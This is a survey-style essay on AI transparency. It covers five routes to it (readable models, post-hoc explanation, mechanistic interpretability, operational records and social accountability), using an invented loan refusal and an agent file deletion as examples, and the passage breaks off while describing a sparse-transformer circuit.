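# Five routes to transparency in AI systems: intrinsic, post-hoc, mechanistic, operational and social

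## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is transparent when a given audience can get and understand the information about the system that they need for a given purpose. Opacity is the lack of transparency. Outsiders have always had trouble finding out how banks, courts and government offices work. AI adds another difficulty, because developers do not write most of the rules that a modern AI system follows. A computer derives them from data, often as a mass of numbers that even the developers cannot interpret.

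People have tried to reduce this opacity in five main ways: building a model simple enough to read, computing an explanation of a model's outputs afterwards, reverse-engineering its internal workings, keeping records of what it did and who approved it, and making somebody answerable for it. The work comes from separate literatures, and this five-part division, which has no founder, is only one way of organizing it.

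People who ask for transparency can need almost entirely different information, as two invented cases show. In the first, a bank refuses a woman a loan because a model estimates from her income, debts and payment record that she is too likely to default. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do about it. In the second, an engineer at a software firm asks a coding agent to clear old data off a server, and the agent deletes a folder that holds a customer's files. The customer wants the files back, and then wants to know what happened and who will pay.

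### What a learned model is

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function: numbers go in and numbers come out. In a learned model, a computer sets the function's adjustable numbers, its parameters, by training: it tries the function on examples and changes the parameters so as to reduce the errors. The bank might use a logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest kinds. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses it too, and gives interpretability as a reason. The formula is

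$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Each *x* is an input variable, such as income or the number of late payments, each *w* is that variable's weight, set during training, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the applicant repays. A model with four input variables has five parameters. If the weight on late payments is −0.8, one more late payment lowers *z* by 0.8 whatever else is in the application, which cuts the estimated odds of repayment to about 45% of what they were.

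A neural network consists of many small functions of this sort, arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one gives zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it), and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), large modern ones have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model proposes (such as running a command or opening a file), and feeds the results back in until the task is finished. The agent that deleted the files therefore consists of a language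 model, some ordinary software, and the permissions that somebody gave it.

Someone can have all of a network's parameters and still be unable to explain its output. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, grants that a person with the weights and an input image could, at least for a smaller network, trace every unit's response and arrive at the output. But they would have only the output they started with and thousands of intermediate numbers. They still couldn't say why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

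Writers have proposed several reasons why this exercise is informative for the bank's five parameters but not for a network: the network's size, its use of continuous numbers instead of symbols, its nonlinearity, its inner units that stand for nothing in particular, and its training on small batches of data in random order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that people already find transparent, such as a small decision tree (a nested set of if–else questions), and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

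A large enough model is opaque because nobody can keep a million nested conditions in mind. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model opaque. A decision tree that answers 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, is nonlinear, and anyone can follow it. Søgaard conjectures that no small model is opaque in this way, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. If he is right, shrinking a network should help, but it would have to shrink a lot. He mentions pruning methods that remove 95% of parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000.

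All of that concerns why a finished network gives a certain output for a certain input, which Søgaard calls inference-opacity. He distinguishes it from training-opacity, where experts cannot say how the training data produced the parameters. Training-opacity arises because the order of the training data matters. If two identical copies of an untrained network are trained on the same data in different orders, different examples will end up influencing them, even if the network has only two parameters. The refused applicant who asks "why?" could therefore be asking what in her application led to the refusal, or which past borrowers' records led the model to refuse people like her. Even when a model is small enough for experts to answer the first question, they may be unable to answer the second.

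### Transparent to whom, and for what?

Søgaard's test assumes that a small decision tree is transparent. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object to this assumption, which they find throughout the technical literature. Their counterexample is a molecular biologist who wants to understand how mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree that predicts the disease from the genome is as opaque to her as a deep network, because neither explains the mechanism. Some neuroscientists who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how a brain-like collection of simple units could carry out the task. Computer scientists rank trees as more transparent than networks because they usually need to check whether the software works, and the ranking is sensible for that purpose.

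A usable definition of transparency needs to include an audience and a purpose. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines something as transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to an audience, and is sufficient for that audience's purpose. Each condition can fail separately, for example when a bank refuses someone credit. If the bank publishes nothing, the information isn't available. If it answers questions only through a form that takes six months, the information exists but isn't accessible to the applicant. If it mails her the formula and its five parameters, she may not understand them. A clear leaflet on how credit scoring works in general would be understandable but not relevant to her refusal. A letter that lets her decide whether to reapply may be far from sufficient for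 a regulator who wants to check a year of decisions for discrimination.

Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency, which is a state of affairs, from openness, which is an attitude of willingness to disclose. An open company can still fail to be transparent if nobody can use what it discloses. Transparency can also come about without the company's consent, for instance through a leak.

It is less settled whether opacity belongs to the system or to the person looking at it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work on computer simulation Hayes and colleagues discuss, defines opacity relative to a person at a given time. A process is opaque to her if she does not then know all of its relevant elements. On that account, a three-line rule is opaque to anyone who hasn't read it, which sounds wrong. Claus Beisbart instead ties opacity to how difficult it is to come to know and understand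 the process. Hayes and colleagues mostly side with Beisbart, whose account also seems more useful in practice, since people can try to remove whatever makes a process hard to understand. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes the same ambiguity across the AI debate, where "opaque" may describe a system or the situation of the humans who deal with it.

"Transparent" can also mean nearly the opposite. Some philosophers of mind and technology call a tool transparent when the user stops noticing it and attends only to the task. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, calls this transparency-in-use and contrasts it with reflective transparency, which is seeing into a system so as to understand or control it. Public demands for AI transparency are nearly always for the reflective kind. The two kinds can conflict: if a coding agent works so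 smoothly that the engineer no longer reads the commands it proposes, it is transparent in use, and the engineer may miss a bad deletion as a result.

Being able to see inside a system may not achieve much by itself. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the tendency to equate seeing a system with being able to know how it works and govern it.

### Where the opacity comes from

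An applicant may be unable to find out why a bank refused her for any of three reasons, which *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes for systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The bank may be keeping the model secret. The applicant may have the details but lack the expertise to read them, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Or the learning algorithm and the scale at which it works may make the model opaque even to an expert with full access. Burrell attributes this third kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

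Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. If a law forces a bank to hand over its model's weights, the model is no longer secret, but a network of a hundred million parameters is still as unreadable as before. Using a simpler model doesn't help people outside the bank if the bank won't show it to them.

Secrecy can have a legitimate purpose. Hayes and colleagues note that it can protect trade secrets and keep people from gaming the system. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, where a borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises her score without making her any more able to repay. If enough people do this, the score predicts repayment less accurately. Hayes and colleagues also describe a cruder kind of secrecy, in which people don't know that an automated system made a decision about them.

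### What there is to understand

Lipton distinguishes two things that a competent analyst with full access to the bank's model might try to understand. Transparency, in his narrow sense, concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else she can learn from the model, for instance from a picture showing which parts of an image mattered, or from a few similar past cases. Such explanations can be useful without revealing the mechanism, and people rely on them all the time. A loan officer, for example, can explain a refusal without describing what her neurons did.

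Lipton then distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The bank's five-parameter formula easily meets this standard. Decision trees are harder to classify, because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path that any one case takes through it. A balanced tree twenty questions deep has about a million endpoints, but reaching a decision on any one applicant takes only twenty questions.

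*Decomposability* requires every input variable, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed input variables, however simple the arithmetic. Lipton warns against trusting these intuitions too far. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency, so an analyst who read that weight in isolation might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

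*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, we can prove that training converges to a single solution, even on unseen data, but deep learning offers no comparable guarantee.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with a huge number of input variables, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This agrees with Søgaard's finding about size, and it means that choosing a "readable" type of model doesn't guarantee transparency unless the model is also small. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

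Creel objects to simulatability because tracing one path through a program shows little about the whole. A program might contain one path that anyone can follow, such as the one that prints an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else. She sorts transparency into three kinds by level of description. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

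Creel's examples from the sciences show that people can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Climate modellers patch their software with fixes that have no theoretical motivation, so a model may run something messier than the algorithm on paper. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their colleagues had not known about. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which reading the code would not reveal. In her analysis, neural networks lack functional transparency. Engineers know the learning algorithm and can trace the arithmetic, but they don't know how the procedure the network has learned produces its results.

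Run transparency is the most urgent kind for investigating the deleted files, because investigators need to know which folder the agent was working in, which version of the model it called and what instruction it had received. Even a complete theory of language models would not supply these details. A complete record of the run would, but it would not show whether the agent would do the same thing tomorrow.

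Facchini and Termine find Burrell's and Creel's divisions too coarse, mainly because both cover only the system's inner structure and workings. One of the forms they add is link opacity, where a model provides too little information about the phenomenon it represents. They have scientific models in mind, but the bank's formula could have the same fault. If it gave weight to the applicant's postcode, everyone could read the weight without learning why people in that district default more often. Link opacity is a fair addition, and it limits what any work on the model can achieve, because a formula fitted to correlations may contain no information about causes.

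### The five routes

Lipton's and Creel's divisions cover only the machine and its data. The customer whose files were deleted also wants to know who allowed the agent to delete files and who will take responsibility, so a classification of the field needs to include organisations.

| Route | What people examine | When | Who does the examining | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic transparency | The model itself, which its makers built so that its own working can be read | From design onwards, and again at any single decision | Developers, validators, sometimes the affected person | How does this model get from input to output? |
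| Post-hoc explanation | The outputs of a finished model, through a separate method | After training, often one output at a time | Analysts, staff and the people who receive the explanation | What mattered for this output? |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Activations and connections inside a network | After training | Researchers with access to the internals | Which internal computation causes this behaviour? |
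| Operational transparency | Logs, versions, instructions, approvals | While the system runs, and after an incident | Operators, investigators and auditors inside the organisation | What did the system do, and on whose say-so? |
| Social transparency | The people and organisations around the system | Before deployment, and after harm or complaint | Affected people, outside auditors, regulators, courts | Who must answer for this, and how can someone contest it? |

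All five routes could apply to the refused loan. If the bank uses the short formula, or an additive model that gives each input variable its own readable curve, an officer can read the reason directly from the model. If the bank uses a network, a separate program can produce an attribution, a score for how much each input variable contributed (Shapley values are a well-known version). The concern with attributions is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. A researcher could look inside the network for a pattern that seems to represent unstable employment, suppress it and see whether the estimate changes. The bank's records would show which version of the model scored the application and who approved its use. A right of appeal would let the applicant take the case to someone with the power to reverse the decision.

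Many machine-learning texts use "feature" to mean an input variable, such as income, but in mechanistic work it means a pattern inside a network, often a direction in its activations, that represents something people can name. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, classes it as a post-hoc approach specific to the model under study. That is right about timing, since researchers study the network after it has been trained. The reason to separate the two is that they involve different kinds of claim. A post-hoc explanation accounts for an output, and it may satisfy a reader even if the network computed nothing like what it describes. A mechanistic claim is about causes inside the network, so a researcher can test it by changing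 the part in question and observing the behaviour.

The line between mechanistic and post-hoc methods is blurred. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide mechanistic methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene on it. A finding based only on observation is closer to a post-hoc explanation than the name "mechanistic" implies. Lipton also says that his own split is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques are designed to identify what particular parameters do.

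The boundary between operational and social transparency depends on who has access to the information, so a firm can have excellent operational transparency and no social transparency. The log of the coding agent's commands provides operational transparency when only the software firm's own staff can use it. It becomes part of social transparency once the customer can demand the log, have an outside expert examine it and dispute the firm's account.

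*Three Levels of AI Transparency* (Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz, 2023) argues that research often stops at the algorithm, and divides transparency instead into algorithmic, interaction and social levels. Intrinsic, post-hoc and mechanistic work would all fall under the algorithmic level, which would hide differences in the kind of evidence they produce. But the scheme has a separate level for users' interaction with the system, whereas the five routes treat that interaction as a question of audience that arises in every route.

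*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) gives the audience a larger role. The four facets are explanation; mediation, meaning the words, images and interfaces that convey an explanation; literacy, meaning the recipient's ability to understand it; and the legal trade-off between the public's need to inspect systems and the reasons for keeping them secret. If a definition makes transparency depend on what people can understand, one way to promote transparency is to tell people to learn more. Larsson and colleagues fear that such a policy may shift the work of scrutiny onto individual users. In the loan example, the refused applicant would have to study credit modelling before she could find out whether the bank had made a mistake.

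## When can a model be simple enough to read?

Officials used readable scoring models long before computers could learn them from data. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess built one to predict which prisoners would violate parole. A man got points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", and anyone with the list could add up his score and object to what it counted. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives this example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She wants computers to build models of this kind from data, with the same accuracy as the alternatives, wherever a decision can seriously harm someone.

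Designers make a model readable by restricting its form before training starts. The training procedure then searches for the most accurate model of that form.

### Rule lists and point scores

A rule list is a series of if–then rules, which a reader applies in order until one fits. Rudin's main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm named CORELS produced it from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and this is the whole model:

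- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

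With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so the algorithm uses theorems that eliminate large groups of them at once. On the Broward County data, it found the best list in under a minute.

A point score adds up small whole numbers. Rudin describes one, produced by the RiskSLIM algorithm, that uses five items to predict whether a person will be arrested within three years. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no points from the other items has 2 points, which a table converts into a 73.1% risk of arrest. A 45-year-old with the same arrest record has 0 points and a 26.9% risk.

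This is a logistic regression, and the table's percentages are 1/(1 + e<sup>−(s−1)</sup>) for a score of *s*. RiskSLIM allows only whole-number weights between −10 and 10, and penalises every nonzero weight. An analyst could instead run an ordinary logistic regression and round the weights, but Rudin reports that the resulting scores tend to be inaccurate. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand before using the algorithm.

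### The loan as a sum

Point scores are crude because they jump at thresholds. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each item with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{base} + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of repayment, the same quantity as *z* in the bank's logistic regression. If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression, and if every curve is a series of steps, it works like a point score. A curve can also stay flat while debts are modest and then drop steeply, a shape that a single weight can't produce. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that appears in many recent comparisons, builds each curve by adding up many small decision trees that use only that curve's input variable.

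Suppose the bank uses a GAM with three input variables and lends when the estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.5, which means log-odds of at least 0. The refused applicant's numbers are:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds | Probability of repayment without this contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | +1.2 | |
| Income | −0.4 | 0.38 |
| Debt | −1.1 | 0.55 |
| Late payments | −0.6 | 0.43 |
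| **Total** | **−0.9** | |

A total of −0.9 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>0.9</sup>), or about 0.29, so the bank refuses the loan. Her debt is the largest single reason, and the only one whose removal would have changed the decision by itself. Removing both the income and late-payment penalties would also have qualified her, though only just, at 0.52. She could also qualify by paying off part of the debt. The debt penalty needs to shrink from 1.1 to 0.2, and the loan officer can use the debt curve to find the amount of debt that gives a penalty of 0.2.

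This explanation is the same calculation that led to the refusal, so it is necessarily faithful to the model.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The bank could instead train a model that nobody can read and attach a second program to explain it. Rudin thinks this is a mistake for high-stakes decisions. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, she argues, the bank could use the explanation as its model. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong about some applicants. An explanation that is wrong 10% of the time, for example, can't be trusted in a particular case.

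A second model can match the first model's outputs while using different input variables, so agreement on the outputs isn't enough to explain the first model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so race could show up in ProPublica's model even if COMPAS never used it.

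COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. According to Rudin, the three-rule list has rates of true and false positives, and of true and false negatives, similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. A longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

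COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The rule list leaves it out too, but any judge can see that by reading it. She can also see that the list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, and she may well find that indefensible. A readable rule can still be unfair, but a judge can find the problem without a statistician.

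I would not lean too heavily on this comparison as evidence about machine learning, though.

 

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. In Burrell's terms, it is opaque because of secrecy, not scale. The comparison suggests that courts were paying for a secret model that was no more accurate than a short list of rules, but it doesn't show how such a list would perform against a large learned model.

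A 2018 credit-scoring contest is closer to the bank's situation. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were, which would at least force the bank to try them.

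Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can't easily charge for a short rule list. She is less sympathetic to the worry that people will game a readable model. If people can raise their credit scores without becoming more creditworthy, she says, the score was probably badly designed. This is a good answer for an applicant who pays off her debt, but it is less convincing for Lipton's borrower, who raises her credit limits and spends the same amount, because the bank may have no equally informative variable that is harder to manipulate.

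### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin's policy would achieve little if accurate readable models were rare. Her reason for expecting them starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of the Rashomon set,

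$$R(F, f^*, \epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

where *F* is the class of models under consideration, *f*\* is the best of them, *L* measures error, and ε is how much extra error we will tolerate. If the best credit model is wrong about 20% of applicants and the bank will accept one more percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21% or fewer.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which the Rashomon set must contain simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the argument in pictures. In them, every possible model is a point in a space, with similar models close together, and the Rashomon set is a region of that space. If every complicated model has a simple model within some small distance δ, then every ball of radius δ that fits inside the region contains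 a simple model. A bigger region has room for more balls that don't overlap, so it contains a larger number of simple models.

This works only if the region is big enough. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise makes it big. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on whether she later loses her job, which isn't in the application, so many models predict repayment about equally well. The paper warns that the effect may be weaker for problems without much noise. Predicting loan default or re-arrest involves a lot of noise, whereas identifying a bird's species from a clear photograph usually doesn't. The argument therefore supports Rudin best in the areas she cares most about, and gives less reason to expect a simple model for images.

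Even when a simple model exists, someone has to find it. *Can we Agree?* points out that computing the Rashomon set is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in general.

### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, which has named columns and one row per case, like a file of loan applications. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that now covers 51 such datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, with an untuned random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) fixed at 1,000. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The leaderboard also reports a method's "improvability", which is how many percent lower the best error on each dataset is than that method's error, averaged over all the datasets.

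These are some of the results that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduced from the leaderboard at the end of October 2026:

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Improvability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned (boosted trees) | No | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes, one curve at a time | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 1,138 | 23.4% |
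| Linear model, tuned | Yes, if it has few inputs | 949 | 34.6% |

XGBoost adds up a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. By the Elo formula, the EBM should beat XGBoost on about a third of datasets. But Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, and the two models' improvability figures are only about three points apart. A bank that chose an EBM over XGBoost would probably lose only a little accuracy.

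The gap to the top of the table is much larger. The top entry, Kumo-Tabular, is a tabular foundation model. Developers train these networks in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. The model then takes a new dataset's labelled rows as context and makes predictions without further training. The EBM should beat Kumo-Tabular on only about one dataset in seventy. A tuned EBM was 333 points behind the top entry when the leaderboard launched in June 2025, and 737 points behind by October 2026. Cheng and colleagues developed one of the competing foundation models, so they have an interest in the results, but their model came eleventh. The top places are still changing. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), another developer's report from November, a new version of LimiX-2 had overtaken Kumo-Tabular.

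Rudin wrote in 2018 that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful input variables. That still looks roughly right when EBMs are compared with boosted trees, but much less so when they are compared with the newest foundation models.

Readable models do better in some other comparisons. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranked EBMs ahead of XGBoost on regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity, from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, however, the tuned EBM was 317 points behind XGBoost, so the ranking clearly depends a lot on which datasets researchers use. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons and found that the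 loss from using a GAM was modest for many tabular problems, and that GAMs were especially competitive on smaller datasets.

Averages can also hide datasets on which simple models fail. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448, while XGBoost scored 0.638.

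Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets to see whether an analyst can tell in advance which kind of dataset she has. For regression she often can, since EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best overall. For classification, which includes the bank's problem, they found no stable ranking, and measurements of the dataset didn't help to predict which method would do best. The bank will have to try several methods. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with the simple ones and measuring what a more complex model adds.

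All these comparisons keep the dataset fixed, which Rudin thinks is unfair to readable models. She once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when her team read the models, then noticed and corrected errors in the data. Comparisons on a fixed dataset can't measure that benefit, though it's unclear from one project how common it is.

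### When a readable form stops being readable

A GAM with 200 input variables has 200 curves. Each is as easy to read as the debt curve, but nobody can keep all 200 in mind. The bank might tell the applicant about only the three largest contributions. If the other 197 were −0.01 each, they would add up to −1.97, more than twice the total that got her refused in the small model.

Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, include such a limit in their definition, which says that a model of a readable type needs no further explanation unless it is too complex for its reader. Rudin notes that a large rule-based model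 can still give a short explanation for each case, though Creel's objection to relying on single paths also applies here.

Plain additive models also can't represent interactions between variables. A GAM of this kind gives the same debt penalty to everyone who owes the same amount, even if large debts are dangerous only for people on low incomes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many variables. Designers can add a term for a pair of variables, such as income and debt, and show it as a coloured grid. But 20 input variables form 190 possible pairs, so designers have to be selective.

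Correlated inputs cause a less visible problem. Suppose the bank adds monthly repayments as an input, and these nearly always rise and fall with total debt. One model might assign the applicant −1.1 for debt and nothing for repayments, another might do the reverse, and a third might split the penalty between them. The three models would make almost the same predictions for almost everyone. Yet the first would lead her to pay down the debt, and the second to spread it over a longer term. Each explanation accurately describes its own model, and the bank can't determine from the data which one to prefer.

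*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) showed that different algorithms for fitting GAMs gave different insights from the same data. The applicant should also be careful with the 0.55 in the loan table, which is what the model would have estimated if the debt penalty had disappeared and nothing else had changed. That condition fails if she has to miss other payments to clear the debt.

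### Pixels, words and named concepts

Everything so far depends on input variables that mean something individually. The brightness of one pixel in a photograph doesn't, so a short list of important pixels would explain nothing. People explain what they see in a picture by pointing to parts of it, and Rudin and her colleagues built networks that copy this approach. The networks learn typical image patches for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, a network scores how closely parts of the photograph resemble these patches and adds up the weighted scores. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. A reader can follow the sum, but a neural network still computes the resemblance, so the reader may not know whether it matched two heads by colour, shape or lighting.

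A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on named concepts instead of the image patches that Rudin's networks use. One part of the model takes an image and predicts concepts such as "has red wing" or "has hooked beak". A second part predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the model mistakes a straight beak for a hooked one, a birdwatcher can correct that concept and get a new answer. Developers need training images labelled with the concepts as well as the species. The step from pixels to concepts remains opaque, but people can at least check its results.

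Problems arise when the concepts don't contain enough information to settle the answer. If two species share every listed concept, a strict bottleneck can't separate them. A model can get around this limit through leakage, where the concept scores carry extra information. For example, a score of 0.91 for "hooked beak" might come to indicate one species and 0.93 another, although both are supposed to mean only that the beak is probably hooked. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that such a score is no longer just the probability that the concept is present. Using only yes-or-no concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Some designs replace each score with a list of numbers to improve accuracy, but these tend to leak more, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

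Leakage matters most when someone tries to correct the model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that a leaking model may be unsafe for clinical decisions. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how corrections can make a model's predictions worse. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts, out of 312 available. Each model also had a side channel for information that the concepts missed. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average error.

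Verghese and colleagues had trained some of these models to do well once all 50 concepts were correct. Even so, 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a point where the predictions were worse than with no corrections. They suggest that correcting one concept while the side channel stays the same can create a combination that did not occur in training. When they added a training penalty for corrections that made the predictions worse, the share fell to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, and all the types of model identified about 78% of the birds correctly. But a doctor who checks three of 50 concepts needs assurance that her corrections will help, which these models can't provide.

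A single word means more than a single pixel, and a model that adds up points for individual words can do simple jobs such as filtering spam. It couldn't have run the coding agent that deleted the customer's files. The surrounding words determine whether "delete" is an order or a prohibition, and the meaning of "old data" may depend on a conversation from the week before. Researchers who want a readable language model have therefore had to look for other designs.

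## Can a large language model be built to be interpretable?

Two recent designs aim to make language models interpretable. A weight-sparse transformer has so few connections that people can trace them. Steerling-8B keeps the usual dense network but splits its final result into contributions from concepts, many of which have names. The sparse models can be understood in more depth, since Steerling-8B's concepts describe only the last step of its computation. However, the sparse models are tiny, much less capable than Steerling-8B, and need far too much compute for what they can do.

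### A network with few connections

In an ordinary language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and many neurons together represent one concept. A common hypothesis, known as superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping patterns.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to stop these patterns from forming. Their models are transformers, like almost all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. Neurons work on one token's list at a time, while attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

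The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code in the usual way, except that after every update, the training program kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It started with a dense network and gradually cut the share of weights that it kept. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

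To check whether the result was readable, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every neuron and channel an on–off switch. Switching a part off froze it at its average value, so it couldn't respond to the input. An optimiser then turned off as many parts as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

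The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues also found that the model could still do a task when they froze everything outside the circuit for it, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task.

Freezing parts of a model at their average values is a fairly lenient test. A stricter one, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant part's value with values it takes on other inputs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test.

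### How the network closes a quotation mark

One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head in a later layer picks out the token that the first neuron marked, and copies the second neuron's value from it.
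3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

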